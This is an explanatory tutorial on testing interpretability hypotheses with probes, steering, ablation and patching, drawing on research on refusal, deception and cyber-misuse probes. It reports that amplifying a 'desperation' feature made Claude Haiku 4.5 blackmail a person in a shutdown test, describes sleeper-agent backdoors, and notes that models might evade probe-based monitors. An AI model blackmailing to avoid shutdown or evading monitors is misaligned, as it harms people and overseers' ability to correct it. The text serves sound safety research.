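# Testing interpretability hypotheses with steering experiments and downstream tasks

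## Activations, hypotheses about them, and three kinds of evidence

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to work out what neural networks learn and why they behave as they do. Much of the current work concerns language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers propose hypotheses about what happens inside these models, for instance that a particular pattern of internal numbers makes a model refuse dangerous requests. There are two main ways to test such a hypothesis. In a steering experiment, researchers change the internal numbers the hypothesis is about and check whether the model's answers change as predicted. In a downstream test, they check whether the hypothesis helps with a task outside interpretability, such as making a model more honest.

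### From a prompt to next-token probabilities

A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which can be a word, part of a word or a single character. For example, GPT-2 splits "Data visualization empowers" into four tokens because "empowers" becomes "em" and "powers" (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024, *Transformer Explainer*).

Take the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from the company Anthropic, and the model continued with "Austin". To get there, a model of this kind (a transformer) first looks up a list of numbers for each token and then passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer does two things. An attention step moves information between token positions, so that the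 list at "is" can pick up something from the list at "Dallas". A second step, the multi-layer perceptron or MLP, works on each position separately. Neither step overwrites the list. Each one adds its result to what was there:

activation after the layer = activation before it + attention output + MLP output

An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token position. Each layer adds to the list it receives, so the activation at any depth equals the starting list plus everything the layers have added so far (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). Their description leaves out a rescaling step that complicates the sum slightly. Because layers work by adding, a researcher can add another list of numbers by hand and let the later layers process the result.

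At the last position, the model converts the final activation into one score per token in its vocabulary, called a logit. A function called softmax turns the logits z into probabilities:

p(token i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Suppose the vocabulary held only "Austin", "Sacramento" and "the", with logits 4, 2 and 1. The exponentials are about 54.6, 7.4 and 2.7, and dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of roughly 84%, 11% and 4%. The program running the model then either draws a token according to these probabilities, which is the only random step, or takes the most probable one. It appends the token to the text and repeats the process.

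### What an interpretability hypothesis claims

"Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the Dallas prompt with Austin" is a statement about outputs, so anyone can check it without looking inside the model. It doesn't explain how the model arrives at the answer. The model could identify Texas as an intermediate step and then look up its capital, or it could have memorised the ending of a very similar sentence in its training data, and either process would produce "Austin".

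An interpretability hypothesis is a claim about the activations between input and output, and it can be wrong even when every statement about outputs is right. For the Dallas prompt, the hypothesis was that some internal components stand for Texas and that the answer depends on them. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the components they had labelled "Texas" and switched on those they had labelled "California", found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model's answer changed to "Sacramento". They also found a shortcut from Dallas to Austin alongside the two-step route, so the two accounts were not mutually exclusive. This was one of their successes; they report satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

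Many hypotheses name a direction, a vector in activation space that supposedly stands for a concept. Under such a hypothesis, the dot product of an activation with the direction measures how strongly the concept is present, and adding a positive multiple of the direction to the activation makes the concept stronger. For example, suppose a two-dimensional activation is (3, 1) and the direction is (0.6, 0.8), which has length 1. The dot product is 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6. Adding twice the direction gives (4.2, 2.6), and the dot product rises to 4.6. Real activations have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same.

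The idea that models store concepts this way is itself a hypothesis, called the linear representation hypothesis. Its strong form covers all concepts, while its weak form covers only some. Barez and colleagues list considerable support for the weak form, but also enough counterexamples that they treat the idea as a useful approximation in some settings.

The hypothesis "this direction carries refusal" implies two predictions. The activations' dot product with the direction should be higher on prompts that the model refuses, and adding the direction to the activations should produce more refusals. A study can confirm the first prediction without testing the second.

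### The causal ladder

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that much confusion in the field comes from failing to distinguish these predictions. They sort the predictions using a ladder from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose three rungs are association, intervention and counterfactual. Evidence from one rung does not by itself support a claim on a higher one. Their running example is refusal. Let y be 1 if the model refuses a prompt and 0 if it complies, and let h be the activation at a chosen layer, or a set of coordinates that a researcher computes from it.

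On the first rung, the researcher collects prompts, records h and y for each, and tests whether h helps to predict y, that is, whether p(y | h) differs from p(y). If it does, the researcher can say that refusal is decodable from this layer, meaning that an outside classifier (a probe) can predict it from h. The result does not show that the layer computes refusal or that the model represents refusal there, because the rest of the network may not use what the probe found.

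On the second rung, the researcher intervenes on the activation. The notation do(h := h′) means that the researcher sets the activation to h′ and lets the rest of the computation run as usual. The researcher then compares the refusal rate under this intervention, p(y | do(h := h′)), with the ordinary refusal rate p(y) or with the rate under some other intervention. Conditioning on h′, as on the first rung, selects the runs in which the activation happened to have that value, along with whatever else was true of those prompts. The do-operation instead forces the value onto runs in which it would have been something else. If the refusal rate changes, the researcher has shown that intervening on this activation changes refusal under the tested conditions.

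That finding is causal but limited. According to Joshi and colleagues, it does not show that the researcher has found *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold up against new jailbreaks (prompts worded to get past a model's refusals). *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) supports the first caution with experiments. It compared several refusal directions that pointed in measurably different ways. Steering along any of them had much the same effect, increasing refusals of harmful and harmless prompts together. The style of the refusals varied, with directions from one dataset producing moral judgements and professional disclaimers, and others producing talk of safety and illegality. A researcher who had tried only one of these directions would have seen it work and might have called it the refusal direction.

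The third rung concerns a single run that has already happened. For example, a jailbreak prompt x₀ produced the activation h₀ and the output y₀, which was harmful compliance. The researcher asks which replacement activation would have turned that run into a refusal. A good answer supports a claim about that run, but extending the claim to other prompts requires a structural model, which is an explicit account of what depends on what.

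A counterfactual experiment can look identical to one on the second rung, because both overwrite h and run the model again. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) shows how they differ. Sampling a token is equivalent to adding a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each logit and picking the token with the largest total. Once those random numbers are fixed, the output is deterministic. A counterfactual replay has to reuse the numbers behind the original text, whereas an ordinary rerun draws new ones. The paper's method therefore infers values consistent with the original text.

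Suppose a prompt leads to refusal in 50% of runs, steering raises that to 80%, and refusal depends on a choice between two tokens. If we rerun the complying runs under steering with fresh random numbers, 80% of them will end in refusal. The share is only 60% if we keep the original random numbers, because every run that ended in refusal before still does, so the extra 30 percentage points must all come from the 50% of runs that complied. The interventional data, 50% before and 80% after, are consistent with both answers. When Ravfogel and colleagues replayed text with the random numbers held fixed, they also found that common interventions had side effects. For example, edits aimed at gender altered unrelated completions.

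A tester can avoid this trouble by always taking the most probable token. Overwriting h and rerunning the model then seems to answer the narrow question about these numbers on this prompt. Questions phrased in terms of concepts are still hard, because nobody can say exactly what the activations would have been "had the model recognised the request as harmful", so nobody knows which values to write in.

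Joshi and colleagues think that most counterfactual claims in interpretability are second-rung results described in third-rung language. They annotated 186 claims from 50 papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence supports. That figure depends on which rung they assigned to verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates", and they blame unsettled terminology more than unreliable findings.

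### Exact access, and what it does not protect against

Neural networks are unusually open to intervention. They are also easier to observe than brains. A neuroscientist can record from only a limited number of neurons, while a researcher studying an artificial network can get every neuron's response to as many inputs as they like, the first advantage listed in the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021). In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025) draw the same contrast with weather, brains and economies. They argue that because researchers can measure and manipulate every small variable in a network exactly, they can hold claims about its structure to a very strict standard. Geiger and colleagues also note that, in one sense, the weights and activation functions already give a complete causal account of what the model does. But nobody can understand the account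 in that form. An interpretability hypothesis offers a simpler account, and the experiment tests whether it is faithful to the model.

The usual interventions read an activation, set it to a new value and rerun the model. Steering adds a scaled direction to the activation. Ablation removes a component or direction, or replaces it with an average value. Patching copies an activation, or part of one, from another run. Geiger illustrates patching with addition in *The Emerging Causal Paradigm in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Suppose a certain part of the activation holds the carried 1 for the prompt "17 + 25 =". Replacing it with the same part from a run on "30 + 47 =", where nothing carries, should then change the answer from 42 to 32. A prediction of a specific wrong answer is easier to falsify than a prediction that the model will do worse, so it supports the hypothesis more strongly when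 it succeeds.

This access doesn't help a researcher who only reads activations, because a confounder, a third factor that causes both of two correlated variables, can mislead them. In the refusal example, an earlier layer might encode some other concept that influences both h and the decision to refuse. Then h predicts refusal even if no later layer uses it. In that case, p(y | h) differs from p(y), but p(y | do(h := h′)) equals p(y) for every h′. More data of the same kind won't reveal the problem, but overwriting h will, because it breaks the link between the earlier concept and h. If the refusal rate doesn't change, h was not causing the refusals.

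Harmfulness is the obvious candidate for such a concept, because models are trained to refuse harmful requests and the two nearly always occur together. Researchers had seen activations for refused harmful prompts and accepted harmless prompts form separate clusters, and had often assumed that the refusal direction also represented harmfulness. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues asked which of the two the clusters reflect and found a separate direction for each. Steering along the harmfulness direction can lead a model to treat harmless instructions as harmful, whereas steering along the refusal direction tends to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of whether the instruction is harmful. The researchers found this difference because they also measured that judgement, and might well have missed it if they had only counted refusals.

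### The order of work

Someone testing a hypothesis such as "this direction carries refusal" can take the steps in roughly this order.

1. Observe. Reading activations is cheap compared with intervening, which takes many runs and often people to judge the outputs, so it makes sense to use it for finding candidates. The product of this step is a hypothesis that names a layer, a direction and a concept.
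2. Intervene, after writing down what should happen. Lindsey and colleagues fixed the labels on their components before they measured the effect of disturbing them, which kept them from fitting the labels to the results.
3. Control. An intervention also changes how the rest of the network processes what it receives, so some of the effect may come from the size of the disturbance or the place where it went in. Comparison interventions show how much.
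4. Limit the claim to what survives. Being able to steer refusal along a direction is one finding, and the claim that the model itself represents refusal along it is a larger one.
5. Test on a task, against the best simpler method. Barez and colleagues warn that even a causally validated mechanism does not guarantee reliable control of the behaviour, so success in steps 2 to 4 cannot stand in for this one.

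After a failure at any step, the tester returns to an earlier one, usually with a narrower hypothesis. Researchers disagree about when the fifth step should come. Some want to test a new theory on a practical task almost immediately, and others would wait years.

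## Finding out what observational analysis has and has not shown

Someone planning a steering experiment usually already has some evidence from reading activations, such as a probe with high accuracy or a list of text snippets that all seem to concern the same thing. Auditing this evidence means writing down, for each item, what somebody measured and what else could have produced the same result. Often the only way to check these alternatives is to repeat the analysis on something that cannot contain the proposed structure, such as random labels or an untrained network.

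### What a probe's accuracy measures

The usual probe is a linear classifier. It takes the dot product of an activation with learned weights, adds a constant, and predicts the property if the total is high enough. Its accuracy on new examples measures how well a linear classifier can predict the property from the activation. Some of that accuracy may reflect the probe's own capacity to learn.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, found a way to measure the probe's share. Their probes read parts of speech from ELMo, a language model of the time. For comparison they built a control task, in which they gave each distinct word one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word occurred. Grammar is no help with such labels, so a probe has to recognise each word and memorise its tag. They then defined:

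selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on random tags. The difference, 4.5 points, is its selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task but only 71.2% on random tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. The larger probe's high score is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since that probe could have learned nearly any labelling of the words. Cutting its hidden layer to 10 units raised its selectivity to 16.6 points and barely lowered its accuracy. Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

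Control tasks assume that activations can't contain the answers to a random task, which *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes. Its prompt-based probe scored 74.48% on random tags, which would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The objection seems right to me as far as it goes, because a random tag is still a function of the word, and activations usually identify the word.

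A more useful control targets the shortcut a tester is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether an activation copied from a model's written reasoning would rescue a failed direct answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. To control for this, the paper shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. It measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one, where guessing gives 0.5. All 50 probes beat their shuffled versions, by an average of 0.284 on Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5 7B, so they were detecting more than position.

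A probe can pass such controls and still track a correlate of the property. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) studied deception probes trained on activations from a pair of contrasting instructions. They found that existing probes relied on spurious correlations and flagged responses that weren't deceptive. The choice of instruction pair accounted for 70.6% of the variance in performance, so rewording the training prompts can yield a substantially different "deception direction".

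Even when a probe reads the right property, the model may not use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs whose main verbs were all in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Yet a probe recovered tense from the simplest of these networks with 82.2% accuracy, against 82.4% for a network trained on the same amount of ordinary data. Much of the information came from the networks' pretrained word vectors. In a related comparison, starting with random vectors instead cut the probe's accuracy from 83.7% to 60.1%, still above the 50% expected from guessing.

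*Amnesic Probing* (2020) directly tested whether a model uses a property by removing that property from the activations and measuring the effect on the model's main task. Barez and colleagues add that the model may use the property even if the result doesn't change, because it may hold a second copy elsewhere.

### Top activating examples

To guess what a neuron or feature represents, researchers commonly run a large collection of text through the model and read the few passages that activate it most strongly. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) applied this method to BERT, an early transformer, using several text collections. On questions from the website Quora, one neuron responded most to questions about the meaning of songs. The same neuron's top sentences described dated historical events on Wikipedia, and people taking things out of pockets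 and briefcases in novels. Looking at only one collection would have led researchers to give the neuron a clear but wrong label.

The researchers also compared neurons with random directions. Two annotators both saw a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of lists of randomly drawn sentences. Their explanation is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the far end of almost any direction contains a cluster of related sentences, and each text collection occupies its own region with its own clusters. These percentages may not carry over to the features of a sparse autoencoder, which come from a different procedure. But adding a second dataset and a few random directions to any analysis of this type takes little extra work.

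### Untrained networks as a control

A network with random weights has learned nothing. If an analysis gives the same result on such a network as on a trained one, the result can't be evidence of what training produced.

This test became well known through image classifiers. A saliency map marks the pixels that supposedly mattered to a classification. The simplest kind uses the gradient, which measures how much the class score would change with a small change in each pixel. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the maps. Plain gradient maps changed, but maps from a popular method called guided backpropagation did not, even with every layer randomised. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model. Other methods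 gave mixed results. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation, although the correlation between the old and new signed values had fallen to about zero. People had trusted these maps partly because they looked right, which they did mostly because they reproduced the shapes in the picture.

A reply, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), argued that the choice of images had affected the result. It used images containing more than one object, so that a good map had to highlight the object that determined the label, and guided backpropagation passed this test. The reply still accepted that a map which doesn't depend on the model can't explain it, but it showed that a failed sanity check may reflect the test images as well as the method.

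Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, applied the same control to automatic feature descriptions. A sparse autoencoder can have tens of thousands of features, so researchers have a language model read each feature's activating examples and write a description. To score each description, Heap and colleagues mainly had a language model judge, from the description alone, whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones where the feature fired.

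Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on several Pythia language models, with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers of matching mean and variance. For the largest model, the description scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. Scores fell to near chance only when the researchers fed the model fresh noise in place of each token. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, so the metric can distinguish the two in some cases.

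The descriptions of the random networks may have been accurate. Random weights preserve much of the input's structure, so a feature may fire reliably on one word, and "fires on this word" is then an accurate description. Heap and colleagues found support for this when they measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected of more abstract concepts, but in the random models they stayed tied to one or a few tokens. A high score shows that someone can predict from the text when a feature fires, but not whether the model learned the feature or, as Joshi and colleagues point out, whether the feature has any causal role.

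### What a feature responds to and what it does

Descriptions built from activating text cover what activates a feature but not how the feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that fires on sentences about business and competition. Amplifying it made the model produce more text about war. Together, the activating text and the output suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither would suggest alone.

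The researchers tested each description against both the feature's inputs and its outputs. For the input test, a language model wrote sentences that should and should not activate the feature, and the researchers checked whether the first group activated it more on average. For the output test, they amplified the feature while the model wrote text, did the same with two random features, and asked a judge model which of the three sets of text fitted the description. Descriptions based on activating examples generally did better on the input test, and descriptions based on the tokens a feature promotes did better on the output test, often by wide margins. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests.

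This matters when choosing which feature to steer. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) gave each feature an input score, for how well the tokens it promotes match the text that activates it, and an output score, for how well those tokens match its effect on the model's writing. Features with high output scores steered well, while those with high input scores were relatively ineffective, even when they looked relevant to the concept. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise found, across several steering methods and tasks, that picking the features most correlated with a behaviour was not the best way to find those that steer it.

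Goel, Kauvar and Turner (2026), in *Downstream Connections Predict Which Features Will Steer Model Behavior*, show that two features can look very similar but have different effects. They asked one of Anthropic's models for the colour of grass in one word. The prompt activated two features in similar middle layers, at the same token. Both had top activating examples about green, and both directly promoted output tokens related to green. The standard descriptors gave no reason to think that one feature, rather than the other, caused the answer. Inhibiting feature B changed the answer from "Green" to "Red", while inhibiting feature A changed nothing.

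The researchers then looked at which later features each one feeds into, ranking the connections by strength and by how often the connected features are active together. Feature A fed mainly into features for hexadecimal colour codes, the six-character strings that web pages use. Feature B fed into features for naming colours across languages and code, including one that promotes saying the word "green". If that reading was right, feature A should matter on some prompt, and the researchers found one. When they asked for the hex value of green and inhibited feature A, the answer changed from 00FF00 (green) to 0000FF (blue). Feature A therefore has a causal role in a different task, so its null result on the grass question would not have shown that it was inert.

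To see whether connections help more generally, Goel and colleagues collected 10 groups of 3 to 5 features that looked alike. In each group, only one feature changed the answer to a given prompt when inhibited. They asked the model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates from most to least likely to be that feature, and converted the rank of the correct one to a common scale:

normalised rank = (rank − 1) / (number of candidates − 1)

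A perfect ranking scores 0, and random rankings average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Normalised rank of the correct feature |
|---|---|
| Top activating examples | 0.457 |
| Activating examples and promoted tokens | 0.446 |
| Activating examples and downstream features | 0.381 |
| All of these | 0.355 |

The ranking was barely better than random when it used only activating examples. Using all the available information, it would place the correct feature in a group of five between second and third on average. The improvement comes mostly from the downstream features, but it was measured on ten groups, and the researchers present the work as preliminary. They also chose groups of similar-looking features, so the 0.457 result applies to hard cases and is little evidence of how well activating examples work for a typical feature.

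Goel and colleagues encountered the same problem in a safety test where an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and could blackmail the person responsible. Claude Haiku 4.5 generally recognises this as a test and refuses to take part. They had several features related to "desperation", but only one had connections that suggested acting on desperation. The others led to features about discussing it. Amplifying the first feature made the model blackmail the person, while amplifying the others had no effect. An auditor who picked a feature by its activating examples could easily have steered with one of the others, seen no effect, and concluded that desperation plays no part in the behaviour.

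### Two informative probes, one working intervention

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, ran probes and interventions along the same directions in several models that handle both images and text. They wanted to know whether such models draw on visual representations when they reason about space from text alone. For each model they took the difference between the average representation of text and the average representation of images, scaled it to length 1, and called the result v. They then ablated it:

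h ← h − α(h · v)v

Setting α = 1 removes the activation h's entire component along v, and smaller values remove part of it. The experiment compared the effect of this removal on written navigation problems, which ask whether a series of steps leads back to the start, with its effect on true-or-false logic expressions.

In Chameleon-7B, ablating v at layer 5 lowered navigation accuracy by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logic expressions by 5.6 points. This agreed with the result of a probe, which separated the two kinds of problem perfectly at that layer using only the projection onto v.

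BAGEL, another of the models, has separate internal routes for understanding and generating images. On the understanding route, a probe along v reached about 73% at layer 27, 2.65 standard deviations better than probes along random directions. But ablating v there, with α = 0.3, had no reliable selective effect. The difference was −7.3 points, slightly in the wrong direction and within the range of chance. Removing 16 directions at once damaged logic (32.3 points) more than navigation (19.7).

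Nobody could have predicted this from the probe results. The BAGEL probe beat random directions by a wider margin than the Chameleon probe did, since in Chameleon's early layers the probe along v was at most about one standard deviation better than probes along random directions. Navigation problems are full of words like "left" and "forward", and logic expressions are full of words like "True" and "and", so almost any direction separates them to some extent. A probe on the whole activation scored 100% at all 32 of Chameleon's layers, so its accuracy doesn't help in choosing where to intervene.

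A direction with low probe accuracy can also have a large causal effect. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the direction with the strongest causal effect separated the two kinds of problem with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%. Ablating it at layer 8 cut accuracy on a task about coloured objects by 75.7 points and left accuracy on a logic task intact. Using probe accuracy to choose which directions to test would have excluded this one.

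The Chameleon result also has a weakness. The navigation problems have yes-or-no answers, so guessing should score about 50%, but the model scored 42% before the ablation and about 14% after it. Some of the drop probably came from the model giving fewer usable answers, in addition to any loss of spatial reasoning. Accuracy did not fall on the logic expressions, which also have two possible answers, so the ablation didn't garble the model's output on every task.

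### When detection is the goal

A probe can be useful even if the model doesn't use the information the probe detects. Barez and colleagues describe a probe that MacDiarmid and colleagues built for "sleeper agents", models trained to behave normally until a trigger, such as a mention of the year 2024, sets off harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues derived the probe's direction from the difference between activations on simple contrasting exchanges, in which the assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The exchanges contained neither the trigger nor the harmful behaviour, yet the probe detected triggered cases with an AUROC above 99%. Triggered and untriggered activations lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. The probe is therefore poor evidence about the mechanism behind the behaviour, but it can still serve as a filter, which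 only has to flag triggered cases.

The best direction for detecting a concept may be a poor one for steering. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions in activation space that most affect later computation. Steering with these probes worked substantially better, but their median accuracy at detecting concepts fell from 93.8% to 90.4%. The unrestricted probes had got their extra accuracy from directions that barely influence what the model does. That accuracy is useful in a monitor, but restricted probes are the better choice for a steering experiment.

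A detector has to work on data unlike its training data, and a correlate that works in one setting can fail in another. This is one reason to care about causes even in detection. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) cites earlier arguments that causal evidence is more robust when the data change. The alternative is to test the detector directly on the kinds of data it will be used on.

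Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, took that approach with probes that flag requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones, partly because they averaged scores over all tokens. If 50 tokens in a 10,000-token prompt look harmful and score 1 while the rest score 0, the average is only 0.005. Using only the highest-scoring tokens helped with long prompts, but making the probes broadly reliable also required more varied training data. The probes matched language-model classifiers that cost much more to run, and Google DeepMind used the findings to deploy probes in Gemini. The probes did little to stop attackers who adapt their prompts to the defence.

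The property may also be too varied for one probe. When Natarajan and colleagues looked for a universal deception probe, the best one improved AUROC by 0.032 over their baseline. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception after the fact improved it by 0.108, so they advise deciding which type matters before building the detector. Detection is harder when the model tries to avoid it. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) leaves open whether its probes would still work in that case, especially if developers also used the probe's score as a training signal, which would reward the model for any change that lowers the score.

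## Turning a hypothesis into a steering experiment

Testing whether a model uses particular activations requires an intervention such as steering, whereas a monitor only has to read them. Most of the work in a steering experiment comes before the steered run.

### Write the prediction first

Suppose a probe separates prompts that a model will answer "yes" from prompts that it will answer "no", and the hypothesis is that the model uses this direction to decide. Before steering, the tester writes down what should happen if the hypothesis is true. Adding the direction should make "yes" more likely, and subtracting it should make "no" more likely. The model should still write fluent text and choose one of the two options, and adding a vector of the same length in an unrelated direction should have much less effect. If the tester doesn't specify which way the answer should shift and what should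 stay the same, almost any change in the output can count as a success.

The prediction can also be a number. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026) defines such a test for models that control robots. If a probe decodes a mug's height from the activations, the researcher shifts the activations along the probe's weights until the probe's output equals a chosen greater height. The model should then produce the movements it would produce for an image of the mug at that height, and the difference between the two sets of movements measures the prediction's error.

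### Build the vector

The usual recipe needs a set of prompts P that show the concept and a set N that do not. The researcher runs the model on both, records the activation h at one layer for each prompt, and subtracts the averages:

v = (mean of h over P) − (mean of h over N)

For example, if the activations for P are (2, 1) and (4, 1) and those for N are (1, 2) and (1, 0), the averages are (3, 1) and (1, 1), so v = (2, 0). The second coordinate varies within N, but its average is the same in both sets, so it is 0 in v.

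Every average difference between the two sets stays in v, including unintended ones, which is a reason to use closely matched prompts. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) uses pairs that differ at a single token, such as requests for instructions to plant a bomb and to plant a flower. The set N can also express the opposite concept or consist of arbitrary text. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) tries both, with 500 model-written responses in each set.

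### Choose the layer, position and strength

Steering then replaces the activation at the chosen layer with

h ← h + αv

where α is the strength. The tester should settle the layer, the token positions and α on data that plays no part in the final score. A search over 30 layers and 10 strengths has 300 chances to find a lucky setting, and that setting will look better on the items used to find it than on new ones.

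*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) split its 100 items evenly between training and testing. It steered at layer 40, which was in the middle of a run of layers with similar probe accuracy and left half the network to process the change. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft et al., 2025) found that steering typically worked at only one or a few layers, so a failure at a single layer is weak evidence against a hypothesis.

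Some researchers add v at every token of the prompt, some only at the last prompt token, and some at every token the model generates. If the vector is still being added when the model picks its final answer, it can affect that choice directly, which complicates any claim about earlier steps.

Steering has no noticeable effect when α is too small. Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain why the output stops depending on the prompt when α is too large. A transformer rescales its final activation to a standard size before turning it into logits. As α grows, αv dominates the sum, until only the direction of v is left after rescaling. They also proved that, in a simplified model, the average prediction error rises with α² near zero, so doubling a small α roughly quadruples the increase in error. They saw the same U-shaped curve of error against α in real language models.

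A researcher can choose the steering strength α in two steps. First, they find the largest α at which the output still depends on the prompt and has not collapsed onto a few tokens. Then, below that limit, they pick the α that makes the concept appear most often without reducing quality by more than a fixed amount.

How far steering moves an activation depends on the length of v as well as on α. With v = (2, 0), setting α = 3 moves the activation by 6 units, but if the researcher has rescaled v to length 1, the same α moves it by 3. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) therefore compares methods by how far they move the activation relative to its size.

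### Run the model and score every output

The runs should include α = 0. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, the model always chose the most probable token, so any difference between outputs came from α alone. The researchers used the run at zero to check that their copy of the model still behaved like the one that had produced the original responses. If the model samples instead, the run at zero shows how often answers change by chance.

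Strong steering often produces answers that can't be scored. *Can Activation Steering Substitute for Prompt-Based Affective Priming in LLM Digital Twins?* (2026) steered models towards gratitude or a feeling of lacking control, and at the highest steering strength only 72% and 77% of the outputs were usable. An effect measured on the usable outputs applies only to those outputs, so a tester should report the share of usable outputs alongside the effect. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues included quality in the score by counting a steered response as a success only if a judge model gave it top marks for the concept, relevance and fluency.

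### Adding, ablating and patching

A signal is sufficient for a behaviour if adding it produces the behaviour, and necessary if removing it stops the behaviour. The kind of intervention determines whether a researcher can test sufficiency, necessity or both.

| Intervention | What the researcher sees | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Add αv to runs without the behaviour | The behaviour appears | Sufficiency |
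| Ablate the direction in runs with the behaviour | The behaviour disappears | Necessity |
| Patch from a run with the behaviour into one without | The behaviour appears | Sufficiency |
| Patch from a run without the behaviour into one with it | The behaviour disappears | Necessity |

Necessity and sufficiency don't imply each other. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows this with a small circuit in which component C produces the output. If C needs both A and B, breaking either one stops the output, but restoring A alone does nothing because B is still wrong. A researcher who only tested sufficiency would conclude that A and B were irrelevant. If C needs just one of A and B, restoring either one brings the output back, but breaking one does nothing because the other still works.

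In real models, some attention heads, the units that move information between positions, start doing a job only when the head that normally does it fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which these backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. Ablating the original head then shows only about 30% of its effect, so a tester could easily underestimate its importance.

Ablation and patching can also rank components differently. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) studied a puzzle-solving network that keeps two internal states. Ablating the first state cut the rate of valid maze paths by 32.5%, while ablating the second cut it by 8.5%. But patching the second state worked better for transferring an intermediate path from one run to another. Probes could read information about the whole path from both states, so they did not reveal this difference.

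Heimersheim and Nanda generally prefer patching to ablation. Ablating an activation by replacing it with zeros removes everything it carried, including the language and topic of the text, and may produce a state that never occurs in normal use. Patching between "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in" changes only the landmark. Steering with a difference of means is similarly selective, as long as the two sets of prompts differ only in the concept being steered.

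### Measuring how far the answer moved

Percentages are a poor scale for comparing effects. A better one is the log-odds margin between two candidate answers A and B:

margin = log p(A) − log p(B)

Softmax divides both exponentials by the same sum, so the margin equals the difference between the two logits. If A and B are the only answers with any real probability, the researcher can convert it back:

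p(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−margin))

Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.60. The margin is log(0.60/0.40), or about 0.41. Steering adds 1.5, which raises the margin to 1.91 and the probability to 0.87. On another prompt, A starts at 0.98, with a margin of 3.89. Adding the same 1.5 raises the margin to 5.39 and the probability to 0.995. Steering changed the margin by the same amount both times, but the probability rose by 27 percentage points on the first prompt and by 1.5 percentage points on the second. The average gain in probability over a test set therefore depends heavily on how many prompts started near 50%.

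The share of answers that flip has the same problem more severely, since an answer flips only when its margin crosses zero. Margins also suit transformers' additive structure, since a component can easily add a fixed amount to a logit. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the logit difference for patching experiments, as does *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023).

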